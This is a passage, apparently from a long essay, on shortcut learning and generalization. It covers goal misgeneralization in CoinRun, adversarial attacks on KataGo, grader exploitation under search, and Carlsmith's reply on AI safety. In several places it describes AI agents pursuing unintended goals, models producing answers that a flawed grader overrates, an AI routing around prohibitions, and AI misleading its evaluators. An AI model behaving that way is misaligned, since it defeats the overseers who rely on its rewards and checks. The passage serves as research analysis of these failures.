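Adding the two conditions gives w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are 0 and 1, so the strong feature no longer affects the model's output. Labelled conflict cases corrected the rule, and one would have been enough here. Inputs that no one can check supply no labelled conflict cases, so training never imposes the second condition. A million more checked examples would only repeat the first condition.

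Real networks can also keep the shortcut and memorize the exceptions, as apparently happened with the bird photographs. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a form of compression and argue that more data can rule out trivial shortcuts. A short rule with a list of three exceptions takes less space to write down than a complicated rule, but with 3,000 exceptions it may not. More data does not help in this way if it contains no exceptions to the shortcut.

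### A proof that the shortcut comes first

In the two-feature calculation, both rules were equally simple. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a related result for a shortcut that is simpler than the intended rule. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The right answer depends on whether the first two numbers are the same or different (the XOR rule), and neither number alone gives any clue to it. The third number usually equals the right answer, so reading it off is a shortcut. The remaining numbers are noise.

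LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed a two-layer network that learns by gradient descent on random batches of examples. Early in training, the weights on the third number, which is the shortcut, grow exponentially. The weights that detect XOR also grow, but from a much smaller start. The network soon gets most examples right by using the shortcut. Examples it already gets right with confidence have little further effect on the weights, so training does less and less to strengthen the weights that detect XOR. As the lists get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on examples where it fails. This happens even with about as much training as the network would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut.

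The theorem requires the share of conflict cases to shrink towards zero as the lists get longer. When LaBonte and Muthukumar kept the share fixed and large enough in simulations, the network eventually learned XOR, although it never fully dropped the shortcut. Separate groups of units handled the two rules. A simplified calculation for one unit shows why the share matters. If λ is the share of conflict cases, then once the shortcut has taken hold, the weights for XOR grow at the rate

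R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ).

This rate is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples are conflict cases, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. It approaches zero as the conflict cases disappear, so the intended rule takes longer to overtake the shortcut. The network is tiny compared with a language model, and its shortcut is as simple as possible, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the network being unable to learn the intended rule.

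### Predicting which feature wins

In 2026, researchers ran similar contests in a real language model, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. In one, they fine-tuned the model to classify passages that were either code with Spanish text or English prose. The model could sort these by language or by whether they contained code. When the researchers then tested it on code with English text and on Spanish prose, it sorted them by language.

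They repeated this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, and gave each feature a number called its feature strength. As with chess ratings, the difference between two features' strengths predicts which one the classifier will follow and how decisively. When the researchers left out a pair and calculated the strengths from the others, they correctly predicted which feature the classifier would follow 92.4% of the time. The choice between rules is therefore far from random, at least for these pairs. It was less predictable when two features were about equally strong, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the classifier followed.

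The strongest features included the language of a passage and the replacement of letters with digits, both visible throughout the text. Harmfulness, falsehood and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken claim) were among the weakest. This ranking is bad for anyone training a classifier to catch harmful text, although harmfulness became more competitive in a model with 27 billion parameters.

The researchers also tried to make classifiers follow the weaker feature. They added one of the two kinds of conflict case to the training set, labelled by the weaker feature, and tested on the other kind. This worked for 69% of pairs but failed consistently when the gap in strength was large. In a separate test with scattered counterexamples, the result depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the training set.

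Fine-tuned classifiers also usually moved towards a feature when told to use it, even though the training set still contained no conflict cases. The two-feature calculation has no equivalent, because its model doesn't process text. The same instructions barely affected probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal activity.

An AI system did much of this work under human direction, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher in charge thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but put the chance that the overall story was right at about 80%.

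### The coin at the end of the level

Shortcuts can also affect what an agent pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still made its way skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but used them to pursue a different goal.

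This failure can be hard to notice from the score alone. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way still got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so most of those successes probably came from running into the coin on the way past.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels, and more randomization increased that likelihood further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

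The optimist can fairly cite these results. Going right no longer worked in every training level, but a huge number of other bad rules still did. For example, an agent could have learned to chase the coin only in levels that resembled the unusual 2%, and go right in the rest. A forecast based only on the number of bad rules that fit the data would therefore have been much too pessimistic. Going for the coin seems to have been the easiest rule to learn once going right started to lose the agent some reward.

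The same remedy worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Performance improved, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They reported that it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards fitted "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" equally well, so they did not determine the agent's preference for colour.

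*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why training sometimes fails to correct an agent that follows a shortcut when few levels distinguish the shortcut from the intended goal. Suppose the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and only 0.5% of the levels distinguish the two. An agent that always follows the shortcut loses at most 0.005 in average reward. If training can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best possible average, it can produce this agent.

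Their alternative is to search for the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the reward it could have earned, and to train on those. An agent that ignores the cheese will keep meeting mazes with the cheese away from the corner. They proved that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization. In their experiments, existing versions did better than ordinary training but still failed in some cases. The method assumes that such levels are available and that the reward in them is reliable. Searching for inputs where a model's answer is furthest from the truth would also require a reliable reward, which nobody can supply for uncheckable inputs.

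### What the standard remedies need

Reweighting makes rare conflict cases count for more during training. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, use a second label that records the spurious feature, such as the background of a photograph. They give each example the weight

P(label) × P / P(label and background together).

Suppose a dataset has two equally common labels and two equally common backgrounds, and the background matches the label in 95% of examples. Each matching combination makes up 47.5% of the data, so its examples each get a weight of 0.25/0.475, or about 0.53. Each mismatched combination makes up 2.5%, so its examples each get a weight of 0.25/0.025, or 10. A mismatched example therefore counts 19 times as much as a matching one, and the background no longer predicts the label in the weighted data. If the data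 contain no mismatched examples, the formula divides by zero. Makar and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every combination occurs.

Other methods don't need labels for the spurious feature in the training set, but they still depend on conflict cases. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a model briefly, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and gives them extra weight in a second round. It relies on the first model learning only the shortcut, so that its mistakes are mostly conflict cases. LaBonte and Muthukumar's result supports this assumption if the first round lasts long enough for the model to learn the shortcut. But if the shortcut gives the right answer on every labelled example, the first model's mistakes can't reveal any conflict cases.

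Another method retrains only a network's last layer, which combines the features that earlier layers have learned. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that this works by giving more weight to the units that have learned the intended rule. The retraining data must include examples on which the two rules differ, because only those examples distinguish these units from the others.

A remedy can sometimes rely on an assumption instead of conflict cases. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) studies tasks in which the core feature predicts the label perfectly and the shortcut doesn't. A model that used only the core feature would be equally confident on every example, so the proposed method encourages equal confidence. It reduced shortcut learning on several image and language tasks without labels for the shortcut. However, the method can't choose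 between two features that both predict the label perfectly. In the two-feature calculation, the rule that uses only the strong feature and the rule that uses only the weak one both output exactly 1 whenever the right answer is +1.

Collecting data from several sources can also help, because a spurious correlation may hold in one source and not in another. *ZIN* (2022) proves that some extra information of this kind is necessary. For any pooled dataset with a spurious correlation, another process, with the core and spurious features swapped, could generate exactly the same data. In pictures of coloured digits, for instance, colour could be the core feature and shape the spurious one. Knowing which source each example came from can show that shape is the core feature if the label's correlation with colour varies between sources while its correlation with shape stays the same.

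How much the data sources differ matters more than how many there are. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that if the spurious feature behaves the same way in every source, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the right rule. In one setting they analyse, halving the difference between sources quadruples the data needed. They also construct cases in which the data are enough to identify the right rule but, if a related problem is as hard as they assume, no practical algorithm could find it.

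If the checkers are always right, the answers they approve fit two rules equally well, giving true answers and giving answers that checkers accept. Collecting checked answers from more subjects, such as physics, law and programming, doesn't change this. Varied data or an instruction to answer honestly might still make honest answering the easier rule to learn, but both would have to work through the model's inductive bias.

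## What adversarial examples show about typical and worst cases

An adversarial example is an input deliberately made to mislead a model, unlike a photograph of a duck on a lawn, which can mislead a bird classifier by accident. In the best-known kind, a researcher changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for people to notice, but the change makes an image classifier switch from the right answer to a wrong one.

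A model can do well on typical inputs and terribly on the worst ones. An adversarial example shows only that a failure exists and that some search can find it. It doesn't show how often the model fails on the inputs that arrive after a distribution shift, which is what matters for a shortcut.

A very simple program might multiply each of 10,000 pixel values by +1 or −1, add the results, and answer "cat" if the total is above zero. Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 30. If someone raises or lowers each pixel by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. If they instead choose each direction to lower the total, changes of the same size reduce it by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, about a hundred times as much, and the answer flips.

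### Features that predict well and mean nothing to people

Many researchers used to treat adversarial examples as aberrations. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they can come from patterns that really do predict the right answer. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, and write the label y as +1 or −1. With E standing for the average over images,

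- a feature is useful if E[y × f(x)] > 0, so it tends to have the same sign as the label;
- it is robustly useful if E[min y × f(x + δ)] > 0, where the minimum covers every small change δ that an adversary may make to the image.

A cat's ears are probably a robust feature, since no invisible change removes them. A non-robust feature also predicts well on ordinary photographs, but an adversary can reverse it without visibly changing the picture.

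To show that networks use such features, the researchers altered a photograph of, say, a cat slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a dog, then labelled it "dog". To a person, a training set of such pictures looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. If the alterations had only exploited meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful about real photographs.

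| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the best evidence that networks learn from patterns people can't see. If every altered cat is labeled "dog", a network that learns from visible shapes will call ordinary cats dogs and get almost everything wrong. The new network got 43.7% right, while guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would score 10%, so it must have learned a good deal from patterns invisible to people. In the middle row, the alterations may also have introduced faint traces of visible features, though a separate analysis by Gabriel Goh found that this effect was small.

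Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some adversarial examples that don't exploit predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. Non-robust features may also be less strange than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some respond to small patterns connected to things people recognize, while others are artifacts of the dataset.

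The artifacts are shortcuts that would fail if the data shifted. The other non-robust features may keep predicting well in new settings as long as nobody tampers with the image. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use these features if they could recognize them. If so, the network is hardly making a mistake by relying on them.

A model's reliance on non-robust features is a problem for anyone who wants to check its reasons instead of its answers. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as models rely on these features, no explanation can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people.

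### Beating a superhuman Go program

Such weaknesses might disappear in a system that was good enough at its task. The board game Go can test this, because its best programs normally play far better than people. Two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program at the time of the attacks, learned by playing against itself. Self-play should help remove weaknesses, because each side benefits from finding the other's, and idealized versions of it provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

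Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs called adversaries purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. An adversary could make only legal moves, but it could query KataGo's network to see how KataGo would respond to any position. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. Against a copy of KataGo with a simple restriction on passing, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

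The researchers then attacked the protected program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often lowers that estimate only one move before the capture.

Go programs search through possible future moves, and researchers measure this search in visits. With 4,096 visits per move, enough to play much better than the best humans, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the new adversary. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

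The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. But a Go expert on the team learned its strategy for beating KataGo from game records, and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Years of ordinary games had given a good measure of its typical play but revealed almost nothing about its worst. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program with this weakness should not be called superhuman. The word fits KataGo's results only against opponents who don't know how to exploit the weakness.

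### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer set 0.08% of the program's training games to start from ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against the repaired program and two other defences. One of those two went through nine rounds of finding an attack and training against it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently.

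| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Another ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
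| Nine rounds, attacked by a newcomer | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then can't capture back because of a rule against repeating positions. All the other attacks in the table use a version of the ring. People find these versions subtly different and about equally easy to defend against.

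The defences did help. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research, reports that the 65% win rate in the first row fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The newcomer's win rate fell from 81% to 4% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute compared with finding a new one. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust.

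KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network learned a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule fails on larger groups. That would be a shortcut, and games between two copies of KataGo might contain too few large rings to correct it. The transformer result suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

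In the earlier two-feature calculation, one labelled conflict case was enough to correct the model. KataGo trained on many ring positions with reliable labels, since the rules of Go determine who won, but it still failed on rings of a somewhat different shape.

These win rates are for programs from 2022 to 2024 and may not apply to the large and very strong new network that the KataGo project announced in April 2026. KataGo is still very hard to beat in ordinary play. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start. Experts had generally expected him to lose even with that advantage, according to the Chinese news site Guancha in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory.

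Newer work on smaller games also finds a gap between typical and worst cases. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied self-play agents that lost some of their legal moves. In versions of a simple poker game, an adversary that chose which moves to remove had a 2.2-fold advantage over random removal when the game had 50 states, and a 4.8-fold advantage when it had 5,531. Ordinary players can't remove an opponent's moves, but the comparison shows how poorly random disruption can predict the effect of targeted disruption.

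Tseng and colleagues note that language models fail badly on adversarial inputs. Image classifiers do too, and attempts to fix them have a longer history of failure. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes a cycle in which researchers propose a defence, others break it, and a new defence follows.

### Carlsmith's reply

In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used image classifiers to make a more hopeful argument. He was replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods would give a superintelligent AI strange, inhuman drives, with disastrous results. Carlsmith accepts that the drives may well be strange. But adversarial examples show that image classifiers also work in inhuman ways, and he thinks they are still reliable enough for real use, even on many pictures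 unlike their training data. He suggests that an AI with strange drives might likewise still refuse dangerous actions in the situations it actually meets.

The claim about image classifiers is empirical, and Carlsmith says he is not an expert on the evidence. That claim is plausible for everyday photographs, but the pneumonia network did noticeably worse on ordinary X-rays from another state, so the absence of an adversary does not ensure good performance.

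Carlsmith's next step is logically sound. Strange behaviour on some inputs doesn't imply catastrophe on the inputs that matter, just as KataGo's weakness didn't stop people from using it to practise and analyse games. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares too often argue only that generalization will be imperfect, when they need to show that it will fail catastrophically. He suggests studying this by training an AI on one set of situations and testing it on another. That works when people can grade the second set, but for inputs they can't check, researchers have to rely on stand-ins, such as Christiano's held-out questions about tone.

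When Carlsmith compares an AI's choices with image classification, he also sets aside the possibility that the training labels are inaccurate or that the AI is deliberately misleading its evaluators. Both problems are harder to rule out when nobody can check the answers.

Recognizing an unusual picture of a cat seems to require a less exact concept of "cat" than producing the most cat-like image possible. When an AI searches for the image that scores highest, any error in its concept can shape the result. Carlsmith thinks that refusing to seize power is more like recognizing the cat. An honest person rules out lying and then chooses among the remaining options on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action or trying to minimize the number of lies they will ever tell. An AI that used its prohibitions to filter options in this way might tolerate small errors in them.

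Carlsmith admits that the required reliability is "radically higher" for an AI that might destroy the world than for an image classifier. Suppose an AI has 1,000 opportunities to do something disastrous and a 99% chance of refusing each one. If the failures are independent, the chance that it refuses all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. To make that chance 99%, the failure rate has to fall to about 1 in 100,000. An image classifier with 99% accuracy on unfamiliar photographs would be impressive, but that accuracy would be little evidence of whether training can reach the higher standard.

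He has two partial answers. Developers can limit what an AI can do, so that it meets fewer dangerous opportunities and a single failure does less damage. And if a few copies of an AI go wrong on strange inputs, the other copies can help deal with them. The second answer works best when copies fail independently, but copies of one model have the same weights, so an input that makes one fail is likely to affect the rest. Even separately built Go programs shared the ring weakness to some degree. The adversary trained only against KataGo won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

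Despite the comparison with image classifiers, Carlsmith thinks strange motives don't by themselves make disaster certain, especially in AIs of intermediate ability. But he calls relying on such systems extremely scary and wants researchers to find an alternative before anyone builds a superintelligence.

### When the worst case becomes the usual one

At a talk in December 2025, an audience member pointed out to Carlsmith that image classifiers don't search for anything, whereas a more capable AI might search hard through possible plans. Carlsmith agreed that intense search makes generalization more worrying. A rare error that matters little when inputs arrive more or less at random can matter a great deal when something is searching for inputs or outputs that score well.

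This can happen without any human attacker. Developers often train a second network, here called the grader, to predict how people would rate an answer, because people can't rate every answer themselves. Suppose the grader is right about 999 of every 1,000 typical answers. The remaining one is a bad answer that it scores above every good one. On a random sample, the grader looks excellent. Now let a model write n answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score. The chance that it keeps a bad one is

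1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Answers written | Chance of keeping a bad one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

The grader is equally accurate on typical answers in every row. A little selection may still be worthwhile, since choosing the best of ten could improve the average answer at a 1% risk. The example also assumes the worst kind of error. If the grader gave bad answers only slightly inflated scores, good answers would often outscore them.

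Reinforcement learning can have the same effect even if the model doesn't write thousands of answers to each question. Training makes the model give high-scoring kinds of answer more often, so it receives more reward for them. If a kind of bad answer scores well, it can be very rare at the start of training and still become the model's usual answer.

Similar arithmetic applies to Carlsmith's filter. Suppose one in 1,000 plans an agent considers is dangerous, gets past the filter and looks more profitable than any safe plan. An agent that considers a single plan will rarely choose a dangerous one, but an agent that picks the most profitable of 5,000 almost certainly will. Carlsmith discusses this as the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, in which an AI that pursues a long-term goal finds a way around each prohibition. He thinks the prohibitions would have to cover enough of the neighbouring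 plans, but isn't convinced that this is very hard. However, refusing bad actions is like ordinary classification only if the agent's planning doesn't favour plans that the filter wrongly allows.

Search can also help. KataGo's own search made it harder to beat, because looking further ahead can reveal that a ring of stones is about to be captured. But searching for answers that a flawed grader scores highly gives no new information about which answers are right.

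When people can recognize bad answers, they can inspect the highest-scoring ones, label the mistakes and retrain the grader. KataGo's developer did something similar with the ring positions, which stopped the known attack but not its variants. Developers can't make this repair when nobody can check the answers. Asking the model for only one answer doesn't help either, because training may already have taught it to produce answers the grader overrates.

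## How well neural networks generalize, and what that shows

The optimist's first premise is that neural networks generalize well across most distribution shifts. Many researchers were surprised that networks did well even on new data from the same distribution as the training set, because a large network could have memorized its training examples instead.

### Networks that can memorize anything

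Statistical learning theory, the classical mathematics of learning from examples, explains a model's good predictions by the limits on what it can fit. If a type of model can fit only a few patterns and one of them matches thousands of labels, the match is unlikely to be luck. But a perfect match is no evidence of learning if the model could have fit any labels.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary image classifiers can fit almost any labels. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones.

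| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | True | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception | Random | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | True | 100% | 76.1% |
| AlexNet | Random | 99.8% | 9.9% |

With random labels there was nothing to learn, so the networks did no better than guessing on the test set. But they still fitted the training set almost perfectly, and this didn't take much longer than with true labels. Standard precautions against overfitting don't explain why the same networks did so well with true labels. The networks in the table were trained without these precautions, and adding two of them (randomly cropping the images and penalizing large weights) raised the Inception network's test accuracy only to 89.1%.

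### Is this mysterious?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that much older ideas explain these results. A model that can fit any data can still generalize well if it has a bias toward simple solutions, which he calls a soft inductive bias. His example is a curve whose formula includes powers of x up to x¹⁵⁰, with higher powers penalized more heavily. The model fits a straight line when the data lie on one, because the higher powers would only add to the penalty, but it uses those powers to fit data that are pure noise. This simple model behaves much like the networks that memorized random labels.

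Wilson also reproduces double descent, in which the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as a model gets more parameters. He traces the effect back to at least 1989 and shows it in a linear model, though researchers often treat it as a mystery of modern deep learning.

A mathematical guarantee makes the idea more precise. Suppose someone can describe a trained model in K bits, using a coding scheme chosen before seeing the data, and it learned from n examples. With 95% probability,

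error on new data ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n).

For 50,000 training examples, the guarantee works out as follows.

| Length of the description | Most that error can rise on new data |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 8 percentage points |
| 10,000 bits | 26 points |
| 100,000 bits | 83 points |
| 166,000 bits | No guarantee (the formula gives over 100) |

The size in the last row is roughly the space needed to write down 50,000 random labels from ten classes, at 3.3 bits each. So there is no guarantee for a network that has memorized random labels, but there can be a useful one for a network with the same number of parameters that has found a compact rule. Wilson cites a guarantee of this type that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6%.

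This still doesn't explain why compact rules should fit real photographs. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that the classical theory had theorems connecting simplicity to good prediction, whereas the newer explanations mostly rely on the word "simplicity". How simple a rule is depends on the language used to describe it. The guarantee is tight only if the rules that fit the data are short in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the data. Wilson cites evidence that both trained networks and real-world data lean towards short descriptions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues would count this as part of what needs explaining. One possible explanation they discuss is that people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in it.

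Both sides accept that neural networks often generalize well to new data from the same source, but the guarantee for short rules covers only such data. A rule that classified birds by their background would be short, so it could have an excellent guarantee for photographs with the usual mix of backgrounds. Any claim that a network performs well after the data shifts needs separate evidence.

### New photographs for old tests

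Rebuilding a test set creates one of the mildest possible shifts. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. They drew new photographs from the original sources and followed the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

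An obvious suspicion was that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old test sets. In that case the newest models should have lost the most, but they tended to lose slightly less than older ones, and the ranking of models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a simple formula predicted the new score well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that the classifiers could not cope reliably with even this small change. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later weakened the second conclusion in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). They found a statistical bias in how the new ImageNet photographs had been matched to the old ones for quality. After they corrected for it, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, so the stable ranking of the classifiers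 is now the more important finding.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether the same regularity holds for larger shifts in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained thousands of models of many kinds, measured each one's accuracy before and after a shift, and plotted the two scores against each other. After they rescaled the scores to spread out values near 0% and 100%, the points often fell close to a straight line. The table gives R², which is 1 when every point lies on the line.

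| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 to photographs taken from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| Satellite images to later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras to new locations, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras to new locations, models without pretraining | 0.536 |

Even old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training image, fell on the same lines as modern networks. This is good evidence for the optimist, because if networks usually relied on shortcuts that broke after these shifts, improving the ordinary score would often have lowered the score after the shift.

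However, models can lose ten points of accuracy after a shift and still lie on a line. Researchers also need labels from the new setting to find that line, and they have none for inputs that no one can check.

Under some shifts, a model's accuracy on familiar data does not predict its accuracy on new data. In one medical task, models had to find tumour tissue in slides from a hospital they had not seen, where staining and imaging were different. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where models that did better on familiar data did worse after the shift. In those cases, a developer who picked the model with the best score on familiar data would have rejected models that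 handled the shift better. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce this inverse relationship.

Averages can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models with better ordinary scores did worse. Jarvis, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, describes chest X-ray models that improved overall but got worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity. The search selected groups using the models' mistakes, so it picks out the cases where the trend is weakest. But some of the groups it found made up more than half of the test set, so the straight line is now best seen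 as a rule about averages.

Researchers have also tried to predict a model's accuracy after a shift without labels from the new setting, which would be very useful for inputs no human can check. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares these methods and finds that they fail when the new data contain groups defined by a strong spurious correlation. The methods worked again when the researchers tested them within single categories, which removed that correlation, so they are least reliable when a shortcut is the main worry.

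### What broad training adds

Pretraining on a large and varied collection often helps, but how much depends on the task. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the same line as other networks for CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, so their accuracy after the shift was about what their ordinary scores predicted. On the wildlife photographs, the pretrained networks followed a clearly different line. On the tumour slides, pretraining didn't make the results at the new hospital any more predictable.

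Variety also helps during fine-tuning. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* fine-tuned two models that process images and text on examples of many different spurious correlations, then tested them on kinds left out of the training. The more kinds the training covered, the better the models did on new ones. But they got worse on ordinary images, so some of the gain may have come from a new shortcut, such as avoiding the obvious answer.

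Language models are better evidence for the optimistic view. In an online discussion, one commenter pointed out that AI assistants follow instructions unlike any they were trained on, and can do so in other languages even when their instruction training was in English. People can check those answers, but nobody had to correct the model separately in each language.

### Drifting towards a cautious guess

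A network might also become cautious on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions often drifted towards one constant answer as inputs became less like the training data. This answer was usually close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. The pattern appeared across eight datasets of images and text.

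One explanation is that each layer of a trained network responds strongly to the kinds of signal that training inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs produce signals that match these less well, so their effect shrinks with each layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's biases, which are constants that it adds regardless of the input.

The training objective determines whether the constant answer is cautious. Kang and colleagues trained one network with rewards of +1 for naming the right class out of ten, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so a network that predicts these rewards should drift towards abstaining, and it did abstain more often as the images got noisier. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training.

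Adversarial examples were an exception to the drift, pushing predictions away from the constant. Speckled noise did the same in a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased. It may have learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, a shortcut that overrode the drift.

Later theory suggests that the drift also depends on a network's design. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that some idealized networks can produce very large outputs far from their training data, and that adding a single layer that rescales internal signals prevents this. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) accepts the results of Kang and colleagues for the networks they studied, but warns that a plausible constant output can be more dangerous than a wild one because people are less likely to suspect it.

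For language models, the default depends on how trainers labelled the hard examples. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on trivia questions in three ways:

- When every question had its correct answer as the label, the model increasingly invented answers as questions became less familiar.
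- When the unfamiliar questions had "I don't know" as the label, it increasingly said "I don't know".
- When the same number of "I don't know" labels fell on random questions, its tendency to say so did not depend on how familiar the question was.

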